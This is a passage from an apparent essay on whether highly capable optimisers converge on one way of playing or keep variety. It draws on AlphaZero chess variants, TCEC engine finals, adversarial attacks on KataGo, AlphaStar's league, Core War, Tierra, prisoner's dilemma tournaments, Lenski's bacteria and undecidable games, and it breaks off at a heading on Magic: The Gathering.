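This criticism is right about Kuhn poker but less convincing for Hanabi. Other-Play prevents agents from giving individual colours private meanings, yet agents trained with its plain form scored 23.93 with themselves and only 15.32 with one another, so the rest of the mismatch must have other causes. One agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Another used colour hints mainly to tell its partner to keep a card, which Hu and colleagues say experienced people don't usually do but can easily understand. Equally skilled agents therefore reached different methods of play from the same rules and goal. Each agent still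 repeats its own method, so a spectator would have to watch several agents to see the variety.

In a large game, randomness can also lead to situations that nobody has seen before, as with the random openings in checkers tournaments. A Stratego player randomises the arrangement of the pieces in order to win, since an opponent who could predict it would know where to attack. Ataraxos then has to work out what to do in an unfamiliar position, and people who watched it found a lot to comment on. It put strong pieces near the front and flags in back corners more often than people do, and it tried bluffs that the people watching considered far too risky. The randomness only kept it from repeating the same game, and its play was interesting because Stratego is complicated enough to make new positions worth thinking about.

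But Ataraxos developed these habits in training, and Niemeijer faced the same ones in the twentieth game as in the first. As in rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player of Stratego doesn't need to respond when its opponents change how they play, but a player trying to exploit them would have to keep changing for as long as they did.

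## How the strongest game-playing systems play

The best chess and Go programs are far stronger than any human in normal play, but they aren't perfect, and chess engines still improve from season to season. They are the closest thing anyone has observed to a very capable optimiser. Designers have published how they built many of these programs, so we can often tell whether a program's variety comes from optimising for wins or from something the designers added.

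### AlphaZero's openings

DeepMind's AlphaZero learns a board game by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result. A search then follows the more promising moves further ahead, and AlphaZero plays the move the search has examined most often.

For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained AlphaZero separately on ordinary chess and on nine variants with slightly different rules. They wanted thousands of different games for each set of rules, but all of AlphaZero's games against itself would be identical without some outside source of randomness, as they explain in a later article, *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* (2022). They therefore chose the first 20 plies of each game (ten moves by each player) at random, favouring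 moves that the search had examined more. After that, AlphaZero played its best move.

Draws became more common in every variant when AlphaZero had a minute per move instead of a second. In ordinary chess, White's average score, counting a draw as half a point, fell from 51.8% to 50.8%. Four variants produced fewer draws than ordinary chess at both speeds. One bans castling, one counts stalemate as a win, and two let pawns advance two squares more often. But the differences can shrink as play improves. Counting stalemate as a win reduced draws by 2.4% at one second per move but only 0.8% at one minute.

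Tomašev and colleagues measured variety in the opening by the entropy of the network's move probabilities. If the moves in a position have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, in nats. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of choices. Two equally likely moves count as 2 choices, while two moves with probabilities of 90% and 10% count as 1.38. The table shows the entropy of the first 20 plies under several sets of rules. The last column gives the typical number of choices at each ply if the entropy is spread evenly over all 20.

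| Rules | Entropy (nats) | Equivalent number of openings | Choices per ply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No castling | 27.65 | 1.0 × 10^12 | 4.0 |
| Torpedo (pawns may always move two squares) | 27.89 | 1.3 × 10^12 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary chess | 28.58 | 2.6 × 10^12 | 4.2 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 29.01 | 4.0 × 10^12 | 4.3 |
| Semi-torpedo (two squares from the second or third rank) | 31.63 | 5.5 × 10^13 | 4.9 |
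| Pawns may move only one square | 38.95 | 8.2 × 10^16 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary chess, all legal moves equally likely | 64.96 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 25.7 |

In ordinary chess, AlphaZero's network treats only about four moves in twenty-six as plausible at each step. Because the choices multiply, this still leaves more than two trillion openings.

Tomašev and colleagues found that chess variants with more decisive games tend to have fewer plausible openings, presumably because players can make fewer inaccurate moves without losing. But the relationship is loose. Of the four variants with fewer draws than ordinary chess, two have slightly fewer plausible openings and two have more.

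A single good defence can remove much of the variety. If White begins by moving the king's pawn two squares, the next 20 plies have an entropy of 23.72 nats. If White begins by developing the king's knight, the entropy is 29.54 nats, equivalent to more than 300 times as many openings. Much of the difference comes from the Berlin Defence, a reply to the pawn move that AlphaZero strongly prefers for Black and that tends to lead to drawn positions. Kramnik used the same defence to take the world title from Garry Kasparov in 2000, when chess engines still rated it as better for White. AlphaZero learned without human games, so it and human players arrived at the defence independently. The main line of the Berlin requires castling, and when castling is not allowed, the two first moves differ by a factor of less than three.

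These figures describe the network's output before any search. The network also learned from games in which the designers had added noise and randomised the first 30 plies to make AlphaZero explore. After searching, AlphaZero plays a single move. The trillions of openings are therefore available in chess, and many are presumably close to equal in value, but AlphaZero would hardly ever play them without added randomness.

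Some of AlphaZero's variety arose without added randomness, in positions where the choice of move did not affect the result. In the variant where players may capture their own pieces, it occasionally took its own queen. Most of these captures were unnecessary and happened in positions it was already winning, because its training gave it no reason to win quickly. In the variant where stalemate counts as a win, it often stalemated an opponent it could have checkmated.

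### Engine championships

The Top Chess Engine Championship, or TCEC, ends each season with a final of 100 games between two engines. If the engines started from the normal position, they would draw almost every game. The opening specialist Jeroen Noomen therefore chooses openings that give one side an advantage, and the engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025), on the blog My TCEC Experience, notes that the engines had almost no freedom to choose the opening variation.

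About half the games still end in draws. The blog put the rate at 50% in its *Season 25 superfinal statistics* (2023), 52% in June 2024 and 47% in June 2025. *Season 28 superfinal games 41-50* (2025) reports 19 draws in the first 50 games of the next final. These figures are weak evidence of how often engines would draw if they chose their own openings. They mostly show how well Noomen judges what size of advantage to give.

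Perfect players would always tie such a pair of games. Stockfish won the April 2026 final by 59 to 41, so at least one finalist is still some way from perfect. It was Stockfish's twelfth win in a row in the final, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. In the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, Blass (2026) found that the last time a loser did worse was seven seasons earlier.

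The paired games also show whether different engines choose the same moves. If both engines choose the same move when the prepared opening ends, the two games of the pair stay identical for at least one more ply. In the 2024 final between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, 12% of pairs diverged immediately, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 26 superfinal statistics* (2024), so the engines agreed on the first free move in the other 88%. Some of those positions probably had one obvious move, and pairs diverged more slowly than usual that season, according to the blog. The two engines search in different ways, but Stockfish's neural networks train on data from the Leela project, according to its documentation, so some of the agreement may come from this shared data.

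Engines can still differ over a whole game. Chessdom (2026) described the style of Reckless, a newcomer that reached the 2026 final, as very aggressive. This is only weak evidence that the strongest engines have distinct styles, because it is a journalist's impression and the games started from lopsided openings, which may invite attacks.

### KataGo's blind spots

An agent may settle on a narrow way of playing because it has found the best one, or because it no longer encounters any others. These two cases can look the same from the outside, but the attacks on the Go program KataGo make it possible to tell them apart.

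Wang and colleagues trained their attackers in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo's network played without search, this attacker won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all of its next thousand games.

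A second attacker, which used about 14% of KataGo's training computation, found a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo often predicts a win with more than 99% confidence until one move before the capture. The attacker won 72% of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat anyone.

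Self-play can miss such errors, although in theory any weakness gives the next version something to exploit. Setting up the ring takes many bad moves, and the attacker that plays them loses to human amateurs. A program training against itself would probably abandon those moves long before discovering that they work, so it would get little practice in answering them.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to supply the missing experience by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The attacker became steadily less successful, and lost all 50 games against one later version. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, by an amount equal to about 7% of KataGo's own training. It began winning again, taking 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% when KataGo examined 100,000. The attacker still captured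 a ring, but set it up slightly differently.

Several of the same researchers tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They tried training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks again involved rings. The weakness therefore isn't limited to KataGo's original network design. It also doesn't come only from too little variety in training, since programs that had practised many ring positions still failed to learn a general rule about them. The researchers identified both too little diversity in training and poor generalisation from the attacks a program has seen as problems.

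Repetitive play is weak evidence of perfect play. KataGo's range of play narrowed while it still judged some positions worse than a beginner would. An optimiser with such weaknesses would have a practical reason to look for more variety, if it detected them.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind had already built a remedy of this kind for StarCraft II, where self-play made agents forget how to beat strategies they no longer faced. In 2019, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues described AlphaStar, which they trained using a league of agents. Only some of these agents had the task of playing well in general.

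The main agents, one for each of the game's three races, were meant to play against people. They trained partly against their current selves and partly against past members of the league, with more games against the opponents that were hardest to beat. A second group, the main exploiters, trained only to beat the current main agents, so they could rely on strategies that would fail against anyone else, as KataGo's attackers do. After a main exploiter won often enough or ran out of time, the system added a frozen copy of it to the league and reset it to a program that imitated human players, so that it would search for a new weakness. A third group, the league exploiters, looked for strategies that the whole league handled badly.

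The finished main agents ranked above 99.8% of the human players on the game's official ladder. Vinyals and colleagues also removed parts of the system in smaller experiments with one race and one map. Main agents trained without exploiters were weaker, and their league was easier to exploit. Agents trained only by self-play earned good ratings but did much worse against some of their own earlier versions, so a good overall rating did not rule out forgetting.

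Human games were even more important. An agent that learned without them ended up far weaker than one that only imitated people. AlphaStar also received summaries of the order in which human players made their buildings and units, and it earned extra reward during training for following them. Without this help, an agent would be unlikely to find most of the openings that people use.

Much of AlphaStar's variety therefore came from people, and the designers built the exploiters to add more. The pressure to win also contributed, since each exploiter had to find a strategy that beat its target. But the main agents met so many strategies because the designers had given other agents a different goal.

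### AZdb, a league rewarded for differing

AlphaStar's exploiters differ from the main agents because they have different opponents to beat. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues rewarded players directly for playing differently. Their system, AZdb, is a team of ten AlphaZero players that share one neural network. The network receives a different label for each player along with the position, so it can play in ten ways.

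The reward for being different depends on where a player's pieces usually stand. For each player *i*, the system keeps a list *ψ*ᵢ of how often each kind of piece occupies each square. It then finds the teammate *j* with the most similar list, at distance *d*. In a position whose pieces are recorded in the list *φ*, player *i* receives

(1 − (*d*/*ℓ*)³) × *φ* · (*ψ*ᵢ − *ψ*ⱼ),

where *ℓ* is the distance that the designers want between players. The second factor is high when the position is more typical of player *i* than of its nearest teammate. The first factor decides whether this is a good thing. If the two players are only half the desired distance apart, it equals 7/8, so the player gains by moving away. At exactly the desired distance it is zero, and only winning matters. Beyond that it becomes negative and pulls the players back together. Without this pull, a player could earn more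 and more reward for being odd while playing badly.

Nine players maximise a weighted mixture of this reward and the result of the game. The tenth, called player 0, cares only about winning.

The players were rewarded for being different, and they developed different habits. One often places its bishop on the long diagonal behind a knight's pawn, another castles late and sometimes on the queen's side, and a third often moves a rook to the third rank. In 3,233 standard openings, the team chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when each player simulated 400 continuations, the number used in training. The average fell to 1.65 with 100,000 simulations, so even these players agreed more often when they searched for longer.

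Zahavy and colleagues suggest that this could be because play generally becomes less varied at high levels of skill, or because the players learned to differ at the search length they trained with. Both explanations fit the average of only 1.26 with a single simulation. A third possible explanation is that players that hardly search have little chance to act on the reward for differing, because that reward is also part of the search.

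### What the added variety was worth

AZdb had its most impressive results on chess puzzles designed to defeat computers. One set of 53 puzzles contains versions of positions by the physicist Roger Penrose and other fortresses, which are positions where one side has far more material but can't break through. People can see this, but engines tend to evaluate the position as a win because of the extra material. In preliminary tests with a smaller training run, ordinary AlphaZero solved under 4% of this set and about 12% of another difficult set.

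However, when Zahavy and colleagues started AlphaZero's training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, it learned to solve 96% of the first set and 76% of the second. After practising on one of Penrose's two positions and its variations, it had a success rate of only about 12% on the other. As with KataGo, AlphaZero had failed partly because it had not encountered such positions in self-play, and practice helped mainly with positions close to the ones it had practised.

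The AZdb team solved 56.6% of the Penrose set after the full training run, with 100 million simulations per position and no practice on the puzzles. On the other difficult set, it solved more than twice as many puzzles as AlphaZero. Some of the scores count a puzzle as solved if any of the ten players solves it, which gives the team ten attempts. But on a set of puzzles from ordinary human games, different players solved more than the best single player did when it had the same number of attempts, each with a different random seed, so their variety helped beyond the extra attempts.

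The effect on complete games was smaller. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler chose 74 opening positions that strongly favoured one side, and each AZdb player played both sides of each position against AlphaZero.

| Who plays for AZdb | Score against AlphaZero | Elo advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0 in every opening | 54.25% | 30 |
| A player selected for each opening from its results in other games | 57.18% | 50 |
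| The best player for each opening, chosen with hindsight | 58.6% | 60 |

Player 0 had no reward for being different, but it still beat an AlphaZero that had played the same total number of training games. Practice with varied teammates probably helped. Player 0 was the strongest player overall but not the best in any single opening, so choosing a specialist for each opening added another 20 points. The games were very fast and started from unusual positions, so the gain might be smaller under normal conditions.

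This gives some support to the case for expecting variety. The designers imposed the differences in style, but the team that had them won more games, so an imperfect system optimising only for wins could have benefited from creating them itself. A system that can run many copies might keep specialists for the same reason that a hospital does. The benefit depends on the players making mistakes, though, because a perfect player would gain nothing from a teammate with another style.

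### Human players after the machines

People have been learning from Go programs stronger than themselves for about a decade, and from chess engines for longer. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using a superhuman program to judge each move against the alternatives. Players made noticeably better decisions after such programs appeared. They also made more moves not seen in earlier recorded games, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

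The sceptic might have expected the opposite, since everyone could now copy the same program. But novelty compared with the past isn't the same as variety among players today. If a hundred professionals learn one surprising reply from the same program, the first to use it plays a historically new move, but the hundred have become more alike. Something like this happened with the early invasion of the corner at the point three lines from each edge. Teachers used to discourage the move, but it became common among professionals soon after programs favoured it.

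*AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, from the University at Albany, describes a second study, which covered nearly 750,000 professional moves and found that decisions improved when players used strategies suggested by a Go program. This is indirect evidence that players are converging, because people who consult similar programs will often get the same advice, but it doesn't measure how much players differ. Shin and colleagues' data, which end in 2021, don't show whether professionals kept finding new moves once the first machine ideas had become standard.

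Human chess shows clearer signs of narrowing, at least in the opening. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* reports that fewer games in top tournaments are decisive than before, and that players take longer to leave the moves they prepared at home. Tomašev and colleagues (2020) noted that some games end before either player has left this preparation. Zahavy and colleagues mention that professionals also changed their style after studying AlphaZero's games. Styles can change while openings narrow if players borrow new ideas from engines and then all memorise the same lines.

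Chess organisers have responded by changing the rules, as checkers organisers did with random openings. Kramnik campaigned for chess without castling, and 89% of the games in the first no-castling tournament, played at high speed in Chennai in January 2020, had a winner. When AlphaZero played this variant, it drew only somewhat less often than in ordinary chess, so most of the wins in Chennai must have come from human mistakes in unfamiliar positions.

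Fischer random chess, also known as Freestyle, starts with the back-row pieces in one of 960 arrangements, too many to prepare for in depth. In 2026 Magnus Carlsen won the first Freestyle world championship officially recognised by the International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2026). He beat Fabiano Caruana 2.5 to 1.5, and the turning point was a game he won from a completely lost position.

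## Simple winners among competing programs

Most of the programs described so far use no in-game resources to think. AlphaStar's neural network ran on DeepMind's computers, and a larger one would not have left AlphaStar with fewer soldiers. The sceptic in the 2022 discussion argued that when an agent has to use the same scarce resource for thinking and acting, the likely winner is a small, fast replicator or attacker that destroys its rivals before they can react and doesn't need to know what they are. He thought intelligence and flexibility use so much of that resource that they are barely worth having, and only in a few niches.

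His examples were Core War, prisoner's dilemma tournaments between programs, and an artificial world called Tierra. He concluded that complex strategies evolve only with protection, such as a designer who intervenes or an environment with resources to spare. Simulated footballers can evolve elaborate skills because their brains lie outside the simulation. If every calculation used up some of their resources, he thought, they would never become more complicated than a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models.

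### Core War

In Core War, a game that dates from 1984, players write programs called warriors that compete in one shared computer memory. The memory is a ring of cells, usually 8,000, each holding one instruction. A simulator places the warriors at random positions and runs one instruction from each in turn. A warrior can split into several processes, which then share its turns. A process stops when it runs a DAT instruction, and a warrior loses when all its processes have stopped. The memory doesn't separate code from data, so a warrior can write a DAT over its opponent's code.

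A bomber writes DAT instructions throughout memory without looking for the opponent. A scanner searches for the opponent before attacking. A replicator copies itself to many places, so the opponent has to destroy every copy. Since all warriors get the same number of turns, a scanner has fewer turns for writing because it uses some for reading.

Longer programs are also quicker to hit. Suppose a bomber repeats three instructions, which move its target a fixed distance along the ring, write a DAT there and jump back to the start. It drops one bomb every three turns. To be certain of hitting an opponent ten cells long, it has to space its bombs ten cells apart, which takes up to 800 bombs and 2,400 turns. Hitting an opponent 100 cells long takes only up to 80 bombs and 240 turns, so a long program needs a plan that works quickly.

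### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when Core War programs, called warriors, have to keep adapting to new opponents. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the warriors and suggested changes to them. In each round, the system searched for a warrior that did well in a shared memory with all the earlier winners. The search used MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm, which kept the best warrior of each kind instead of only the best overall. Without this variety, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

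As a baseline, the researchers ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. Warriors that the language model wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7% of the human ones on average. After 1,000 steps of search against each target, the resulting specialists together beat or tied 96.3% of the human warriors. But a single specialist beat or tied only 27.9% on average, so most did poorly against warriors other than their target.

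The main experiment had 96 independent runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. Kumar and colleagues tested the winner of each round against 317 human-written warriors and measured its generality as the share it beat or tied. Average generality rose over the rounds. They used a warrior's scores against these opponents to describe its behaviour, and these scores became more alike across runs. They also used a language model to turn each program's text into a list of numbers. These lists stayed about as varied as before, so the programs were converging on similar results but not on the same code. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

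They also say the convergence is weak. It doesn't appear in every run and emerges only when they combine many runs. They fitted a logarithmic curve to the data, on which each equal drop in variety multiplies the number of rounds needed by the same factor, so complete convergence would take an enormous number of rounds. Behaviour also changed more slowly as a run went on, but they partly expected this because each new opponent makes up a smaller share of the opposition than the one before.

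Like Nash clustering, their measure of behaviour is based on results rather than methods, so it could treat a bomber and a replicator as nearly identical. Kumar and colleagues still saw a diversity of strategies in battles between the evolved warriors. Their measure of code, by contrast, may register differences in comments or labels that don't affect how a program runs. But a simple linear model predicted 44% of the variation in generality from the same lists of numbers, so strong warriors presumably share some features of their code.

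Training against the full history of opponents, instead of only the previous winner, reduced the number of three-warrior cycles by 77%. This is partly because of the task itself, since a sequence in which every warrior beat all its predecessors would contain no cycles. The reduction doesn't mean that Core War contains fewer cycles than people thought.

The experiment partly supports the sceptic. The warriors that did best on average ran many processes in a small part of the memory, which makes them hard to kill whatever the opponent does. The strongest example Kumar and colleagues print beats 80% of the human warriors. But another of their examples combines bombing with replication. They also didn't report whether successful warriors became shorter or simpler. No warrior could be longer than 100 instructions, so nothing very complex could have won. GPT-4.1 mini is also a small model from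 April 2025. Larger models didn't do significantly better in preliminary tests, but those tests can't show what much more capable models would invent.

The language model ran outside the memory the warriors were fighting over, so its work took no turns from them. A short program can win a contest like this even when finding it took a great deal of computation. The sceptic's argument applies most directly to machines that have to think for themselves while they compete, and less to a designer who can think first and then build simple machines.

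### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs have no task except to copy themselves. Ray, a biologist, wrote a self-copying program of 80 instructions and released it into a memory of 60,000 instructions. The simulator gives the programs short slices of processor time in turn. Once the memory is about 80% full, the simulator starts to remove programs, mainly old ones and those that make many errors. It also makes occasional random changes to the programs.

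Ray doubted that Core War programs could evolve because, he wrote, almost any random change to a program in an ordinary machine language breaks it. He designed Tierra's language to tolerate such changes. Kumar and colleagues instead had a language model propose more sensible changes.

Before copying itself, Ray's original program measures its length by finding markers at its beginning and end. Changing a single bit can turn another marker, at the start of the copying routine, into a second end marker. The program then measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only its first 45 instructions. The offspring lacks the copying routine, but programs in Tierra can run one another's code, so it can use a neighbour's. Such parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

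The parasite resembles the small, fast replicator that the sceptic predicted, but it can't take over. When parasites become too common, hosts become scarce, and most parasites are too far from a copying routine to reproduce. Those parasites make errors and die, and the hosts recover. Ray also found programs that resisted parasites or exploited them. The table gives one example of each kind, though they didn't all come from the same run.

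| Program | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 80 | Runs its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own routine, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Can use the resistant host's routine |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Makes parasites that run its code copy it instead of themselves |
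| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Reproduces only beside a similar program |
| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social programs and takes control as it passes from one to the next |

These results support both sides. The social programs and the cheater are shorter than Ray's original, and none of the programs does anything we would call thinking. Yet Ray wrote only the first of them, and most of the others can succeed only because of what their neighbours do. Their variety came from competition over memory and processor time.

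Ray could adjust how strongly evolution favoured short programs by changing the rule that set each program's time slice. The slice was proportional to the program's length raised to some power. With a power of zero, all programs got equal slices, so a program half as long as another could reproduce roughly twice as fast. A power of one removed this advantage by giving longer programs proportionally more time. In long runs with a power of one, programs of about 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, and then programs of 400 to 800 instructions replaced them within a couple of million steps. When the rule favoured large programs, one run produced programs more than 23,000 instructions long.

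This fits the sceptic's claim that complexity needs a generous environment, though a long program isn't necessarily a sophisticated one. But Ray's most detailed observations of parasites came from runs that favoured small size, so scarcity didn't prevent that kind of variety. In one test he turned off mutation and started with hosts of 20 different lengths. After 30 million steps, only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the test with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 lengths remained after 35 million steps, counting the parasite. He compares the parasite to a keystone species, which keeps other species from disappearing. This is a single comparison, and hosts of different lengths may do much the same thing, so some of the diversity the parasite preserved may have been only in how the programs were written.

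### Prisoner's dilemma tournaments

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting is always better in a single round, but over many rounds a program can reward cooperation and punish defection.

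Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It was the simplest program submitted, and it also won a second, larger tournament. Axelrod didn't penalise programs for using more computation, so a simple program can win even without such a penalty. Tit for tat probably won partly because its predictability made it easy for other programs to cooperate with it.

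Tit for tat isn't the best strategy against every set of opponents, as two small tournaments illustrate. In each, every entry plays every other entry once, in a match of 200 rounds.

| Entries | Tit for tat | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of tit for tat, one of always defect | 799 each | 408 | not entered |
| One copy of each program | 799 | 1,204 | 600 |

In the first tournament, the two copies of tit for tat earn 600 points each from their match with each other. The defector gets 5 points in the first round of each match but only 1 in every later round, for a total of 204 per match. If a program that always cooperates replaces one of the copies, the defector earns 1,000 points from its match with that program. The remaining copy of tit for tat scores the same as before but now finishes second.

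Axelrod calculated that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won his first tournament. Someone entered it in the second, and it came 24th. In 2004 a team from the University of Southampton took the top three places in an anniversary tournament by entering dozens of programs that recognised one another by their opening moves. Most of them then sacrificed their own scores to help a few chosen programs. The kind of signalling that Czarnecki and colleagues used in their proof about very long cycles was therefore also a practical way to win.

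Unlike Core War, these tournaments don't favour attackers in general. Tit for tat never outscores its opponent in a match, but it wins tournaments because it cooperates so often. A program that exploits others needs enough entries it can exploit, and it may eliminate them if success determines which programs enter the next tournament.

### Bacteria in a flask

Bacteria offer a test in which nobody designs the competitors. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single laboratory strain. Every day, researchers transfer about 1% of each population to fresh liquid containing a small amount of glucose. If scarcity always favoured one type, the one best at living on glucose should eventually take over each flask.

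Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced DNA from all twelve populations at intervals of 500 generations. They found coexisting lineages in most of the populations, nine of the twelve according to *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community*. In those nine, two lineages coexisted for tens of thousands of generations, and both kept adapting.

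Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023), in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, explain how this works in the best-studied population. One type grows about 20% faster on glucose, partly by using a quicker process that releases acetate as waste. When the glucose runs out, both types can live on the acetate, but they have to reorganise their metabolism first. The shortest possible delay is

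*β* / (*λ*ₘ − *λ*),

where *λ* is a type's growth rate on glucose and *β* and *λ*ₘ are constants estimated from experiments. As *λ* approaches *λ*ₘ, the delay becomes endless. The slower type switches sooner and eats much of the acetate before the faster type is ready.

The slow type feeds on acetate that the fast type releases, and this protects whichever type becomes rare. The slow type has plenty of acetate when the fast type is common, but when the fast type is rare there is little acetate, and growing quickly on glucose matters more. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the food. When they added a lot of acetate, the slow type no longer depended on the fast type's waste and eliminated the fast type. Coexistence also ended when they replaced glucose with glycerol, on which the bacteria release no acetate.

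The same study suggests a limit to the variety. In its simulations, adding a clearly different third type always eliminated one of the three. The researchers ran the simulation 10,000 times from random starting points, and it always approached the same pair of growth rates. A more recent paper, *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential*, supports this. It found that when researchers grew the slow type alone, a new second type could appear, even with bacteria from points more than 30,000 generations apart. But the new type generally couldn't invade a flask that already contained both of the original types. The second type's niche seems to have stayed available for a very long time, but only for one type at once.

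Conditions in the flask change over the course of each day, because the food arrives once and then runs out. *Beware batch culture* predicts that the two types wouldn't coexist permanently if the supply were continuous. In its simulations, types that had evolved under periodic feeding survived together for hundreds of generations after the switch to continuous feeding, until one lineage took over. Coexistence isn't always permanent under daily feeding either. *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick, 2015) describes two lineages that lived together for more than 6,000 generations before one died out.

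Other microbes don't always split this way. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* questions whether stable coexistence is a general result. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* reports no separate lineages after about 3,000 generations with very little energy. That may have been too short, since new lineages took an average of about 16,000 generations to appear in Lenski's experiment.

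### When scarcity makes room for more than one design

Ecologists often ask whether a type can increase when it is rare. Two types can usually coexist if each can grow from small numbers while the other is common. If one has the advantage in every mixture, it will replace the other, however slowly. We can't tell from scarcity alone which will happen.

When competitors all use the same resource in the same way, one design tends to displace the others. Programs in Tierra that differ only in length come close to this case, and the longer ones gradually disappear if extra length takes extra time. Digital Red Queen favours general-purpose warriors for a different reason. Each round selects one winner by its overall result against all the earlier winners, so a specialist that beats only one of them doesn't survive. Selecting a single winner can therefore eliminate strategies that would persist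 in a population.

Scarcity creates a niche when the most common type leaves something that another type can use better. The slow bacteria use acetate, and Tierra's parasites use a copying routine. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors exploit programs that always cooperate. The second type depends on the first, so it would lose its advantage if it replaced the first.

The number of niches may still be small. The bacteria had two foods, and in the simulations they settled into two types. Tierra's programs could exploit one another as well as the memory, so each new kind of program could become a resource for the next. But this exploitation could also reduce variety. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, and for a time nearly all the survivors were close relatives. Because these programs were so similar, they could depend on their neighbours to reproduce, and the cheaters exploited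 that dependence.

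## Open-ended settings: unsolvable games and changing environments

The programs in Tierra and the bacteria in Lenski's flasks had few resources to compete for, and the rules of chess never change. An optimiser in the wider world, by contrast, might never run out of new problems. The defender of variety in the 2022 discussion thought mathematics alone could provide an endless supply, because no single method solves every problem that might matter to a paperclip maximiser. Other researchers have built environments that change as agents learn, so they can observe how long new behaviour keeps appearing.

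### What undecidability means

A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, usually an infinite one. It is undecidable if no computer program answers every question in the family correctly. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Running the program gives the answer if it stops, but a program still running after a billion steps might stop on the next step or run for ever.

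Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. A single yes-or-no question has a right answer, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" solves it, even if we can't tell which. Similarly, for any finite list there is a table of right answers. The defender's argument therefore works only if the optimiser keeps encountering new questions from an undecidable family.

A time limit can also make an undecidable problem decidable. To find out whether a program stops within a billion steps, we can run it for a billion steps. Chess on an infinite board may be similar. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) reports that nobody knew whether a program could always tell if White can force checkmate on such a board. But Brumleve, Hamkins and Schlicht had proved that a program can always tell whether White can do so within a given number of moves. An agent with a deadline may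 care only about limited questions like these. They can still be much too hard to answer in practice, as with ordinary chess, which is decidable but unsolved.

### Rabin's game

In 1957 Michael Rabin described a three-move game in which one player can always win, but no computer program can play the winning strategy. Ann chooses a positive whole number. Ben sees it and chooses another, and then Ann chooses a third. Poonen's version uses a particular set of numbers, *S*, whose members a computer can list one after another. Ann wins if the sum of the first two numbers is in *S* and the third number gives that sum's place in the list. Otherwise Ben wins.

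The proof needs a kind of set that the logician Emil Post discovered. One such set, *S*, is based on a numbered list of all the programs that print whole numbers. For each program number *i*, *S* contains the first number the program prints that is larger than 2^*i*. Many programs never print one and add nothing. A computer can list the members of *S* by running all the programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, so an umpire can check Ann's third number by generating the list that far.

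Ben wins if he makes the sum fall outside *S*. A winning number always exists, because infinitely many numbers are outside *S*. Suppose a program could find a winning reply to every number Ann might start with. A second program could then print the resulting sum for a first number of 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. These sums would grow without limit, and none of them would be in *S*. But the second program is number *i* in the list, for some *i*, so *S* contains the first number above 2^*i* that it prints. This is a contradiction, so no program can win every time.

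No program can play this version of the game perfectly, but Ben can play almost perfectly by picking numbers at random. Only the first 19 programs can add a number up to 2^20 (slightly more than a million) to *S*, so at most 19 of those numbers are in *S*. If Ann starts with a small number and Ben picks his at random between one and a million, his chance of losing is at most 19 in a million. If she starts with a larger number, he can pick from a wider range.

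### Magic: The Gathering

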